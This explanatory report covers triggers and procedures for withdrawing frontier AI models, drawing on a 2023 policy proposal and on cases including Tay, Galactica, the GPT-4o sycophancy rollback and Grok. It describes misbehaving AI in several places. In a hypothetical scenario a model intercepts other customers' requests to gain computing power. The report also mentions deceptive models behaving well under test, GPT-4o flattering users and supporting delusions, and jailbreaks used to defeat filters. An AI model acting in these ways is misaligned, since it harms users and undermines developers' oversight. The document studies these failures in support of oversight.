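# When to withdraw a frontier AI model: triggers from infrastructure failures, interactions between agents and capability jumps

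## What it means to withdraw a model, and what a trigger is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies build these models and sell access to them, and other businesses build products on top of them. Like any product, a model can prove faulty or dangerous after release. Its developer may then have to limit what it does, go back to an older version, or take it off the market.

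Testing before release catches only some of a model's dangers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) give two reasons in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Some dangers appear only in open use, where a model encounters other systems, determined attackers and untested uses. A model can also become more capable after release, for instance when users find a better way to connect it to other software. The report uses "deployment correction" for any measure that limits a model already in use. It lists several situations that could call for one, including faults in critical infrastructure, dangerous interactions with other AI agents and a gain in capability in a sensitive field.

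### How a model reaches its users

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends mostly on who holds its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows the usual commercial routes. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow within days. Customers use ChatGPT, OpenAI's own app, while developers use the programming interface (API), through which their software sends a prompt to the model and gets an answer back. With either route, OpenAI controls access to the weights, so a user it cuts off can no longer run the model.

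Cloud partners complicate this a little. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock as places to get the model. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that Amazon runs it on Bedrock's own inference engine, the system that turns prompts into answers. Microsoft sells it through its Foundry platform. The developer can still withdraw the model from such a service, but may need the partner to act. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to require any partner with access to the weights to carry out the developer's decisions. They add that a cloud company may be able to switch a model off entirely, depending on its contract and technical access, but only the developer can remove single features.

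OpenAI's gpt-oss models, by contrast, are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. OpenAI does not serve them in ChatGPT or through its API. The *gpt-oss model card* warns that attackers could retrain the models to get around their refusals, and that OpenAI would have no way to add protections or "revoke access". O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework for the same reason. A cloud company that finds a harmful copy on its servers can turn it off, much as a web host can take down an illegal site, but this does not affect copies on private machines. If a model's weights are stolen, its developer is in the same position as if it had published them.

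For an open-weight model, the decision therefore has to come before publication. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has set conditions for opening the weights of its future models.

### Five kinds of correction

A developer that still controls access to a model has many options short of withdrawal, which O'Brien and colleagues sort into five kinds. Two of the examples below are hypothetical. OpenAI built the checks on GPT-6 Astra into the launch, but a developer could add the same kind of filter after launch.

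| Kind | What the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Ban particular people or groups (a blocklist), or admit only approved ones (an allowlist) | OpenAI blocked users in Italy |
| Limits on frequency of use | Cap prompts or calls to other software per hour, or the total number of users or applications | Hypothetical: a company cuts the hourly prompt allowance after users turn its model into agents that run without a break |
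| Limits on capabilities or features | Shorten the text a model can take in at once, stop users from retraining it, filter its answers, reduce its autonomy | OpenAI runs automated checks on GPT-6 Astra to block harmful responses |
| Limits on purposes | Prohibit high-stakes applications, offer only narrower versions, cut off tools such as web browsing | Hypothetical: a developer forbids the use of its model in self-driving cars |
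| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market, cut the power to its machines, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | OpenAI took its detector of AI-written text offline because of low accuracy |

The milder measures also have practical limits. Banning a user requires knowing who the user is, which is easy for a paying customer and much harder for someone who reaches the model through another company's app. Banning high-stakes uses requires the same knowledge. Removing a dangerous capability is also difficult. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback, a common method, steers a model away from dangerous answers without deleting its ability to produce them. Even a small technical change can break a customer's product. If the developer halves the length of text that a model accepts, every application that sends prompts over the new limit stops working.

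Developers can combine measures, and the allowlist is the most useful one to add to the others. In the hypothetical case of the runaway agents, the company cuts the prompt allowance for everybody except approved customers in fields such as energy and emergency services, so that the restriction does not itself cause an emergency. An allowlist does not always work. In another of the report's scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to defeat the safeguards of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer considers keeping approved customers connected, but removes all access because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

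### Stopping a release, and undoing one

News reports often describe very different decisions as "pulling" or "pausing" a model. The main dividing line is whether anybody already uses it.

In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that "didn't quite meet the bar", in words quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Two months later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both are stopped releases, which cost the developer money (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays") but don't take a working service away from customers or leave anyone needing a replacement.

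A developer can restrict, roll back or withdraw a model that is already in use. A restriction keeps the model in service but with fewer users, lower limits, fewer features or fewer permitted purposes. A rollback replaces the released version with an earlier one. A withdrawal ends all general access, temporarily or permanently, so customers need a fallback such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

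Rollback is not listed separately among the five kinds, but O'Brien and colleagues use it in their example of a model that helps someone design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer keeps the current model running only for safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. This combines a rollback with an allowlist. The rollback makes sense only if the older model lacks the fault, and a developer that has not checked this may have to withdraw both models.

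### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that starts a stated response when it is met. "We will act if the model proves dangerous" does not qualify, because it does not specify what counts as dangerous, what the company will do or who decides. A usable trigger has six parts: a signal that someone measures, a threshold for that signal, a response, a person with authority to order it, a deadline, and a condition for the model's return.

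One scenario in *Deployment corrections* contains most of them. A language model with internet access has been on the market for a week. One night a user asks it to develop a universal antiviral drug, and the copy of the model working on this task decides it needs more computing power. It gets this by intercepting other customers' requests and replacing them with pieces of its own work. From 1 a.m., about 15% of requests get answers unrelated to the question.

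The signal here is the share of answers that customers mark as unsatisfactory, and the threshold is 3%. When the share passes 3%, the API automatically closes to all but a short list of essential users. Night staff in the security team read the unsatisfactory answers, see that they all concern biology, and conclude by 5 a.m. that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep. The team leader consults the company's written plan and shuts the model down without asking either of them.

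The staff were wrong about the cause at that point, since the hacker was the model itself. Their mistake did not matter because the trigger was a symptom that customers could see, and the plan allowed a shutdown before anyone knew the cause.

O'Brien and colleagues also do not specify whether the scenario's 3% limit is a share of all requests or of the answers that people read. Only about a tenth of the stray answers reach a human reader who could mark them. Marked answers could therefore make up at most 1.5% of all requests in the first hour, and would reach 3% only when the fault had spread to 30% of requests. But their share of the answers that people read could pass 3% almost at once. The choice of count could delay the response by an hour or more, which shows how exactly a signal has to be defined.

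A machine, one person or many people can hold the authority to act. A filter that blocks a pathogen design has to act automatically, because the harm is done once the text has left the system. For slower decisions, O'Brien and colleagues point to the Andon cord, which lets any worker on Toyota's production line stop it. They also want people to be able to act when no threshold has been crossed, since whoever wrote the thresholds will have missed something.

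The report gives a good argument for including a deadline, but none of its worked examples has one. In 2012 a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American brokerage, cost the firm $440 million in under an hour. Under a plan that starts with "an emergency meeting is called", the meeting might not have convened in that time. A deadline settles what happens if the meeting has not taken place or reached a decision by then.

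Before a withdrawn model returns, O'Brien and colleagues ask for extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors, and for an "extremely high bar" if the model has shown that it can cause a catastrophe. In the antiviral scenario, the company keeps even its older models offline until it knows whether they could behave the same way. A customer contract that guarantees a minimum uptime puts pressure on the developer to restore a dangerous model early, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest including an exception for such cases.

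### Two errors

Any trigger can fire when nothing serious is wrong, leading the developer to withdraw a sound model, or fail to fire while a dangerous model remains in service.

Withdrawing a safe model breaks the products that customers have built on it, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the interruption could cause deaths. Keeping a dangerous model in service can be catastrophic. Lowering the threshold for withdrawal reduces the chance of missing a real danger but makes it more likely that a false alarm will take down a working service. A very low threshold doesn't reliably protect the public either, because when alarms are frequent and mostly false, staff learn to ignore them and may ignore a real one.

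O'Brien and colleagues propose setting different thresholds for different responses. A weak signal is enough to switch on an extra filter, which does little harm if the alarm was false, while a shutdown requires much stronger evidence. This is the best reason for having five kinds of correction. This approach works less well for a fault that spreads in minutes, because the strong evidence may arrive after the damage.

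The two errors also harm different people. A developer that withdraws a sound model immediately loses revenue and reputation, and perhaps customers to a less cautious competitor. If it keeps a dangerous model in service, much of the harm falls on outsiders, possibly months later. A company deciding during an incident therefore has a reason to wait. That reason is weaker before release, when the model has no customers, which is a large part of the case for setting triggers then.

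### Tay and Galactica

Two early withdrawals show how companies acted when the stakes were low. Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that answered people on Twitter, on a Wednesday in March 2016. Some users coordinated to make it abusive, and it was soon posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft shut it down early on Thursday, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post; O'Brien and colleagues say it ran for 16 hours.

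In the apology reproduced in The Loop's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. It didn't specify a test for this or say who would judge the result. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft then inadvertently put Tay back online during testing. Tay got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, until the company took it down again.

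Meta's Galactica, released in November 2022, was a family of language models trained on scientific text. The public demonstration produced fluent nonsense, and Meta closed it after three days. *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) attributes the closure to the model's tendency to invent things and its underwhelming performance. Meta acknowledged this tendency in its own description of the model, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, which says it is "often prone to hallucination".

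Closing the Galactica demonstration ended the one route to the model that Meta controlled, but it did not withdraw the model. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) quotes the team's announcement, which said that it had "paused the demo for now" and that researchers could still have the models. Within two weeks, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that the code was still open to anyone. The largest version is still available on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, where Meta's page for it shows 701 downloads in one month.

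The decisions to withdraw Tay and Galactica were quick and caused little disruption. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from them that shutting down a misbehaving model is not unusual, but they add that neither model had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. They expect companies to be less willing to shut down a model that many products depend on.

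## The 2023 proposal that named the three triggers

O'Brien and colleagues published *Deployment corrections* in September 2023. Two months earlier, speakers at a US Senate hearing had discussed the need for ways to recall dangerous AI models from the market. By then, researchers had written about testing models before release, but very little about what a developer should do when the tests miss something.

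The three triggers come from a footnote in the paper by O'Brien and colleagues. In the main text, they describe situations ranging from mild ones, which a developer can resolve by banning a troublesome user, to severe ones, where harm "can arise even from proper use by an authorized (allowlisted) user". The footnote gives three examples of the severe kind: a new model proves unreliable or insecure in critical infrastructure, it has "dangerous interactions with other autonomous agents or platforms", or its capability grows "in a relevant domain". O'Brien and colleagues do not define these conditions further.

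If an approved customer can cause harm while using the model properly, banning people does not help. The developer has to change the model itself by removing a feature, cutting its autonomy, going back to an older version or withdrawing it. An allowlist that preserves access for essential customers can also leave them exposed to the model's faults. In the antiviral scenario, where a model hijacked other customers' requests, essential customers kept their access after the automatic limit took effect, and about 15% of their requests still got unrelated answers. If those customers run a power grid or an ambulance service, they need a fallback more than continued access, because the allowlist keeps a faulty model running where its faults do the most damage.

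The capability example fits the footnote less well, because a new skill, such as virology, does harm mostly when someone misuses it. The argument for acting on the model is that the developer cannot tell in advance which users will misuse it.

### Why danger appears after release

O'Brien and colleagues name two sources of danger. One is gaps in testing, which arise partly because a laboratory differs from open use. The tests were also immature in 2023, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to check them all. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Some harms develop slowly, for example when job losses leave a critical industry short of skilled people.

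Improvements after release are harder to plan for, because the developer may have no part in them. Outside researchers may find ways to connect the model to new tools, make it work as an agent, or write better prompts automatically. The developer may also ship a series of small updates without repeating its safety tests. These changes can come much faster than a new base model, which takes months to build. A test result therefore applies to the model with the tools and limits it had on the day of the test. O'Brien and colleagues recommend testing updated versions regularly after release.

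### Four stages

The framework has four stages, which O'Brien and colleagues adapted from a US government guide to handling computer security incidents.

In the preparation stage, the developer works out how its model could cause a catastrophe, sets thresholds, writes a response plan and trains staff to carry it out. It also agrees on fallbacks with customers whose services people depend on.

Monitoring draws on repeated capability tests, automatic checks of prompts and answers, reports from outside researchers, and the news. Staff then separate real incidents from false alarms and from authorised activity such as a planned security test.

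Execution begins once staff have confirmed a serious incident. The developer alerts the authorities, moves critical customers to their fallbacks, and tries both to contain the harm and to remove its cause. If a user has obtained a design for a dangerous pathogen but has not passed it on, closing the account may be enough to contain the harm. If the design is already circulating, the developer has failed to contain that harm, but it can still restrict everyone else's access to prevent a repeat while it works on a repair.

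During recovery, the developer tests the repair, decides whether to restore service, and investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem. If it cannot find a sound repair, it may have to decommission the model.

The borrowed framework is weakest at the repair stage. A software company can often find and replace the faulty lines of code, but retraining a model may leave the dangerous ability in place. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a repair might take a lot of experimentation and could introduce new faults. Users may therefore have to wait much longer for the model to return than they would for a software patch.

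### Scenario: agents after a raised limit

In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, Company A has sold its model safely for a long time when it substantially raises the hourly prompt limit at users' request. Some users have been building agents that used up the old limit within minutes and then sat idle for the rest of the hour. The higher limit makes these agents useful, startups package them for ordinary customers, and they spread widely.

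Journalists then discover that opposition forces have used such agents in a campaign to destabilise the government of a small country. Separately, a global network of agents turns out to be working together to obtain American trade secrets about computer chips through cyberattacks, targeted phishing and data analysis, and nobody knows who is prompting them.

Company A's security team learns of this from the press. The team's manager alerts the head of information security and arranges an emergency meeting. The company already has a plan for users who extend the model's abilities in dangerous ways, and it brings back the lower allowance for everyone except pre-approved critical customers. It notifies its other customers, discusses fallbacks with critical customers it had not pre-approved, and informs government agencies and other developers. Over several months, it identifies the culprits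 and adds tracking and further restrictions, then lifts the limit.

The company changed a number in its terms of service without retraining the model, and that change turned a collection of experiments into a working technology. A developer that tests only new models would have had no reason to run a test then. The company also found out late. Its plan covered this situation but apparently had no signal to detect it, such as a sudden rise in accounts sending prompts around the clock.

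### Scenario: a withdrawal caused by another company's leak

In the other scenario, Company C has offered its model through an API for six months, with filters that have so far prevented misuse. Then the weights of a rival's best model leak. That model is weaker than Company C's, but anyone can now run it without supervision, and people use it to develop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. (O'Brien and colleagues call them prompt injection attacks.)

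Company C's monitoring system detects a sharp rise in these attacks and automatically removes the users it catches. At almost the same time, people on Twitter describe attacks that the filters missed. The model is giving out many kinds of dangerous information, including a process for making rabies airborne. The company cannot close the gaps fast enough, so its security team calls an emergency meeting, and the company withdraws the model completely, even for approved customers and outside testers.

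Critical customers switch to less capable systems or to human staff. Developers and regulators discuss whether other models on the market have the same weakness. Company C then gets a copy of the leaked model and uses it to train better defences. It tests the result, perhaps with outside certification, before restoring service.

The capabilities of Company C's model stay the same throughout this scenario, but the tools available to attackers change, so a trigger based on the model's own test scores would not have fired. Company C has to withdraw its model because another firm's model leaked, and nobody can withdraw the leaked model. The framework does not cover open-weight models, but this scenario shows that an open-weight model can still force the withdrawal of a closed one.

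Neither scenario really illustrates the footnote. Both involve people misusing a model, and Company A eventually solves much of its problem by identifying them. Only the antiviral scenario starts with a legitimate request from an ordinary customer.

### The pathogen threshold

O'Brien and colleagues describe one threshold in words, for the threat that a model makes biological weapons easier to design and accessible to more people. The model crosses the threshold if there is clear evidence that someone has used it to design a new dangerous pathogen, or to design a harmless biological agent by drawing on similar abilities. The company then calls an emergency meeting and combines a rollback with an allowlist until it has fixed the problem.

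Including the harmless agent is the best part of the example. If a developer waits for a real pathogen design, that design may already be in circulation by the time the developer acts. A student who designs a harmless virus with the model's help shows that the ability exists before anyone is hurt. But biologists also design harmless agents for good reasons, so legitimate work could meet the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues don't say how similar the abilities have to be, or how much of the work the model must have done.

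The 2023 proposal adds that one threat may need several thresholds, including some for the model's skill in fields such as virology or protein folding. A developer could measure that skill before any user had shown it, but the proposal gives no test or score.

### Who may order a correction

O'Brien and colleagues do not recommend how a company should divide authority. They set out three choices that its response plan has to settle.

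The company has to decide which corrections happen automatically. Besides the filter that blocks pathogen designs, O'Brien and colleagues suggest automating the response to someone copying the model's weights, because that is as irreversible as releasing a pathogen design. Nuclear reactors similarly shut down automatically when sensors detect abnormal readings. For decisions left to people, the plan should name who takes over if senior managers cannot be reached.

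An AI company also has to decide how many people can stop the model. Toyota's Andon cord lets every worker on the line stop production. Amazon has given its customer support staff a similar power to flag a product or remove it from sale after reports of defects. This approach is attractive for an AI company because the first person to notice a fault will often be a junior analyst reading strange answers at night.

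The analogy has limits because pausing a widely used model can break thousands of other companies' products at once. One way to reduce this risk would be to let any analyst switch on a filter or lower a usage limit, but reserve full withdrawal for a few people who are always on call. O'Brien and colleagues do not propose this division, but it fits their advice to demand stronger evidence for harsher measures.

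O'Brien and colleagues also describe the pauses in Covid-19 vaccine trials in 2020, where restarting required more approvals than stopping. When a participant fell ill, the trial's investigator reported it to the company, which informed the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and recommended whether to resume, and regulators reviewed its recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. They admit that this process can be cumbersome, but it protects against a company that pauses quickly and then resumes because it is losing money.

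The last choice is whether the plan is binding or only advisory. A company can make some responses automatic by programming them into its systems. For the rest, O'Brien and colleagues suggest public commitments, penalties for ignoring the plan, or legal duties. American law already requires healthcare and financial firms to have procedures for security incidents, and requires nuclear and chemical plants to submit emergency or security plans to the government.

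### What the proposal leaves open

For the footnote's three conditions, O'Brien and colleagues do not say how many failed requests at a power company, what behaviour between agents, or how large a gain in capability would justify a withdrawal. Their subjects for future research include when automatic corrections should fire and what should be required to bring a model back.

The 2023 proposal acknowledges that monitoring is difficult. A popular model produces more data than a security team can read, which adds to the problem of frequent false alarms. The proposal recommends grading the alerts, recording every false alarm and every miss, and continually adjusting the thresholds. This helps less against patient attackers, who can spread their activity over weeks so that no single event looks unusual.

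Competition is the more serious problem, because a company that fears losing customers might not use a plan that works. Open-weight models may soon match the withdrawn model, in which case withdrawing it helps only for a short time. Companies may even test less thoroughly before release because they expect to correct mistakes later. O'Brien and colleagues suggest sharing information through industry bodies and, more unusually, a mutual insurance fund like those of shipowners, which would cover part of a company's loss when it has to pull a model.

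According to the proposal, a severe case would need cooperation across the industry, as its antiviral scenario illustrates. After shutting down its model, the company presses the whole industry to keep existing models off the internet if their training used more than 70% as much computing power as the dangerous one, and to release no new models above that threshold. Every competitor would have to accept a costly restriction because of a fault in another company's model.

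### Later attempts to fill the gaps

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) observe that the 2023 proposal deals with how a company organises itself and leaves much of the engineering unexplored. They ask for methods of shutting a model down without disrupting the services that depend on it. They also note a conflict with scientific research, because researchers cannot repeat an experiment on a model that its developer has altered or removed.

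On capability jumps, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearinghouse through which developers, US agencies and other companies would share early information about dangerous new abilities. This would help in the leaked-model scenario, where several companies need the same warning. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which published the 2023 paper, has also proposed "differential access" for cyber capabilities, in which developers shape access to favour defenders. IAPS wants developers to give defenders an advantage even under the strictest version, which denies access by default. This offers an alternative to complete withdrawal when a capability protects as well as harms.

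Companies were slower to write down when they would act. An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) applied the four-stage framework to the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found that none had a clear, detailed plan for incidents after release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed a developer's policy that offered "full market removal" as a last resort, the same phrase that O'Brien and colleagues had used. The policy scored 25% on its commitment to pause because it did not state precisely what would trigger a pause or a removal.

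The industry's own account in 2026 was similar. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had put part of the 2023 advice into practice in March 2025, when its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. But its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) still described incident response for frontier AI as "nascent". It recommended written plans and rehearsed escalation but set no thresholds for withdrawing a model. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, called current practice fragmented and sometimes improvised. They wanted plans to cover when to cut off API access or roll a model back, and to give someone clear authority to do it. Some of them work for a company that sells security services to AI developers, and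 they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. The Forum's members, though, have no obvious reason to understate how prepared they are.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) offers the most promising answer to the missing numbers, a definition of an incident that doesn't need them. Under the proposal, a developer would have to write a "national security case" for its system before release. Any later event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. If the document claims that the model's filters stop it from helping with cyberattacks, a jailbreak that defeats the filters would be an incident, whether or not anyone foresaw that method. The leaked-model scenario would count as an incident on the first day, even though the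 model itself had not changed.

A rule this broad could also overwhelm the agency with minor reports, a danger the Frontier Model Forum raises about loose definitions in general. The rule triggers only a notification, after which the agency can coordinate an emergency response if it sees fit. For the rule to trigger a withdrawal, the developer would also have to state beforehand which claims must hold for the model to stay on the market.

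## A released update rolled back: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. By the following May, the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o so sycophantic that OpenAI reversed it within days. The model flattered users heavily and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI published two post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

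### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the model even more sycophantic. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it has not published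 an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

### Good test results and a warning from the testers

Before release, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of questions covering subjects such as maths, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users, though the company also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Yet its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, had a section against it, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

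OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

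The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured approval and return visits, and a flattering model can do well on both. OpenAI had also used approval to train the model.

Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new version, told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers worried more about the change in tone. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault before release, and OpenAI's post understates their warning.

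The update's metrics were good, but the testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the trial users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers could advise against a release but could not stop it.

### The rollback had no visible threshold

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained and posted examples. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had also supported delusions.

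OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday it had concluded the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

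A flood of complaints therefore prompted the rollback. Neither post-mortem mentions a threshold for rolling back, such as a number of complaints or a test score, or names the person who made the decision. OpenAI relied on judgement, which worked within days because the evidence was overwhelming and the previous version was ready to use.

In March, judgement had worked less well on a weaker signal. People had sent Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, puzzling emails saying that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. He asked senior staff to look into it. But the company's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. OpenAI was not yet scanning conversations for psychological distress, so a threshold for it would have been of little use.

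The case provides little evidence about the three triggers in the 2023 proposal. It involved no infrastructure failure, no interaction between agents and no dangerous new skill. The fault was also unusually easy to see, because users readily posted the model's absurd compliments online. Someone who gets help with a cyberattack has good reason to keep quiet, so a developer cannot expect the public to raise the alarm as quickly about that kind of misuse.

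### The older version had the same fault

OpenAI went back to a late March version, which staff called GG and OpenAI described as having "more balanced behavior". But Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima also says the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

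According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further than GG because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst version but left a milder form of sycophancy in the default model until August. OpenAI had no sycophancy test to run on its older versions before the rollback.

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not prove that the chatbot caused the crises or show how many would have happened with an earlier version, but they suggest that the harm extended well beyond the four or five days when HH was in service.

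### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said it would now formally treat behaviour problems (hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality faults) as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. Previously, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

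The commitment would have given the testers' doubts a formal place in the April decision. But it includes no limit on flattery and no rule on who can veto a release, so managers could still have preferred the favourable numbers. It also applies only to launches, and OpenAI did not say what would make it withdraw a version already in use.

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But the commercial pressure remained. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

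### Grok in July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dealt with a cruder fault about ten weeks after the GPT-4o rollback. Its chatbot Grok answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, traced this to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. The update had accidentally brought back some old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and keep the reply engaging. Grok therefore echoed extremist posts. xAI found the responsible lines by removing instructions and observing the effect. Musk's first explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant" with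 users, fits less well, because some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting.

The faulty update was live for 16 hours, as long as Tay in 2016. The fault therefore ended at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI says its team noticed the bad replies that morning and began investigating immediately, so at least three hours passed between the discovery and the suspension. In its statement, xAI does not say whether staff found the replies themselves or learned of them from users, and it gives no threshold for the suspension.

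xAI paused Grok's replies on X but left the private chat running, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported. This was a restriction on one feature, and it suited a fault in how Grok read public posts. The company could have paused the replies before it knew the cause, as the staff did in the antiviral scenario. A few hours without a reply bot would have cost users very little.

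### Users demand the old model back

OpenAI's next attempt to remove GPT-4o shows how much more disruptive a withdrawal can be. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. The software developer Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Users protested, and some cancelled their subscriptions. On 8 August, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

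The version OpenAI removed in April was a few days old, and many users disliked it. By August, GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). People had built working habits around it, and some had come to see it as a friend.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts from X that used the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss "a huge blow". Others wrote of grief, and some had given the model a name.

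Lai also found that demands about users' rights were more common in posts that described the change as forced or imposed (52%) than in posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice (15%). The first group contained only 31 posts, and all 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, so the result is suggestive at best. Still, it fits the complaints about the lack of warning. Lai recommends measures such as optional access to the old model, which would make sense for an ordinary upgrade. If the old model is harmful, though, optional access would continue to expose the people most attached to it.

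GPT-4o's habit of affirming users' feelings made it popular but also made it dangerous to some of them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its removal. The protests against removing GPT-4o therefore showed how much people would miss it, but they were poor evidence that it was safe. In October 2025, Altman said that some users loved GPT-4o and that it was harming others, but he promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being.

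OpenAI had meanwhile tried a milder correction. In September 2025 it began switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. This restriction targeted only the dangerous uses, but it also changed the model that users had fought to keep, and they protested against it too.

### The retirement in 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and newer models offered similar warmth. The usage figure understates demand, because only paying customers could select GPT-4o, and they had to find it in a submenu for every new chat. To Vima estimated that even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

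People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that safety was also a reason. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. If that account is right, the retirement, six months after the first attempt, was partly a safety withdrawal. By then, a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users.

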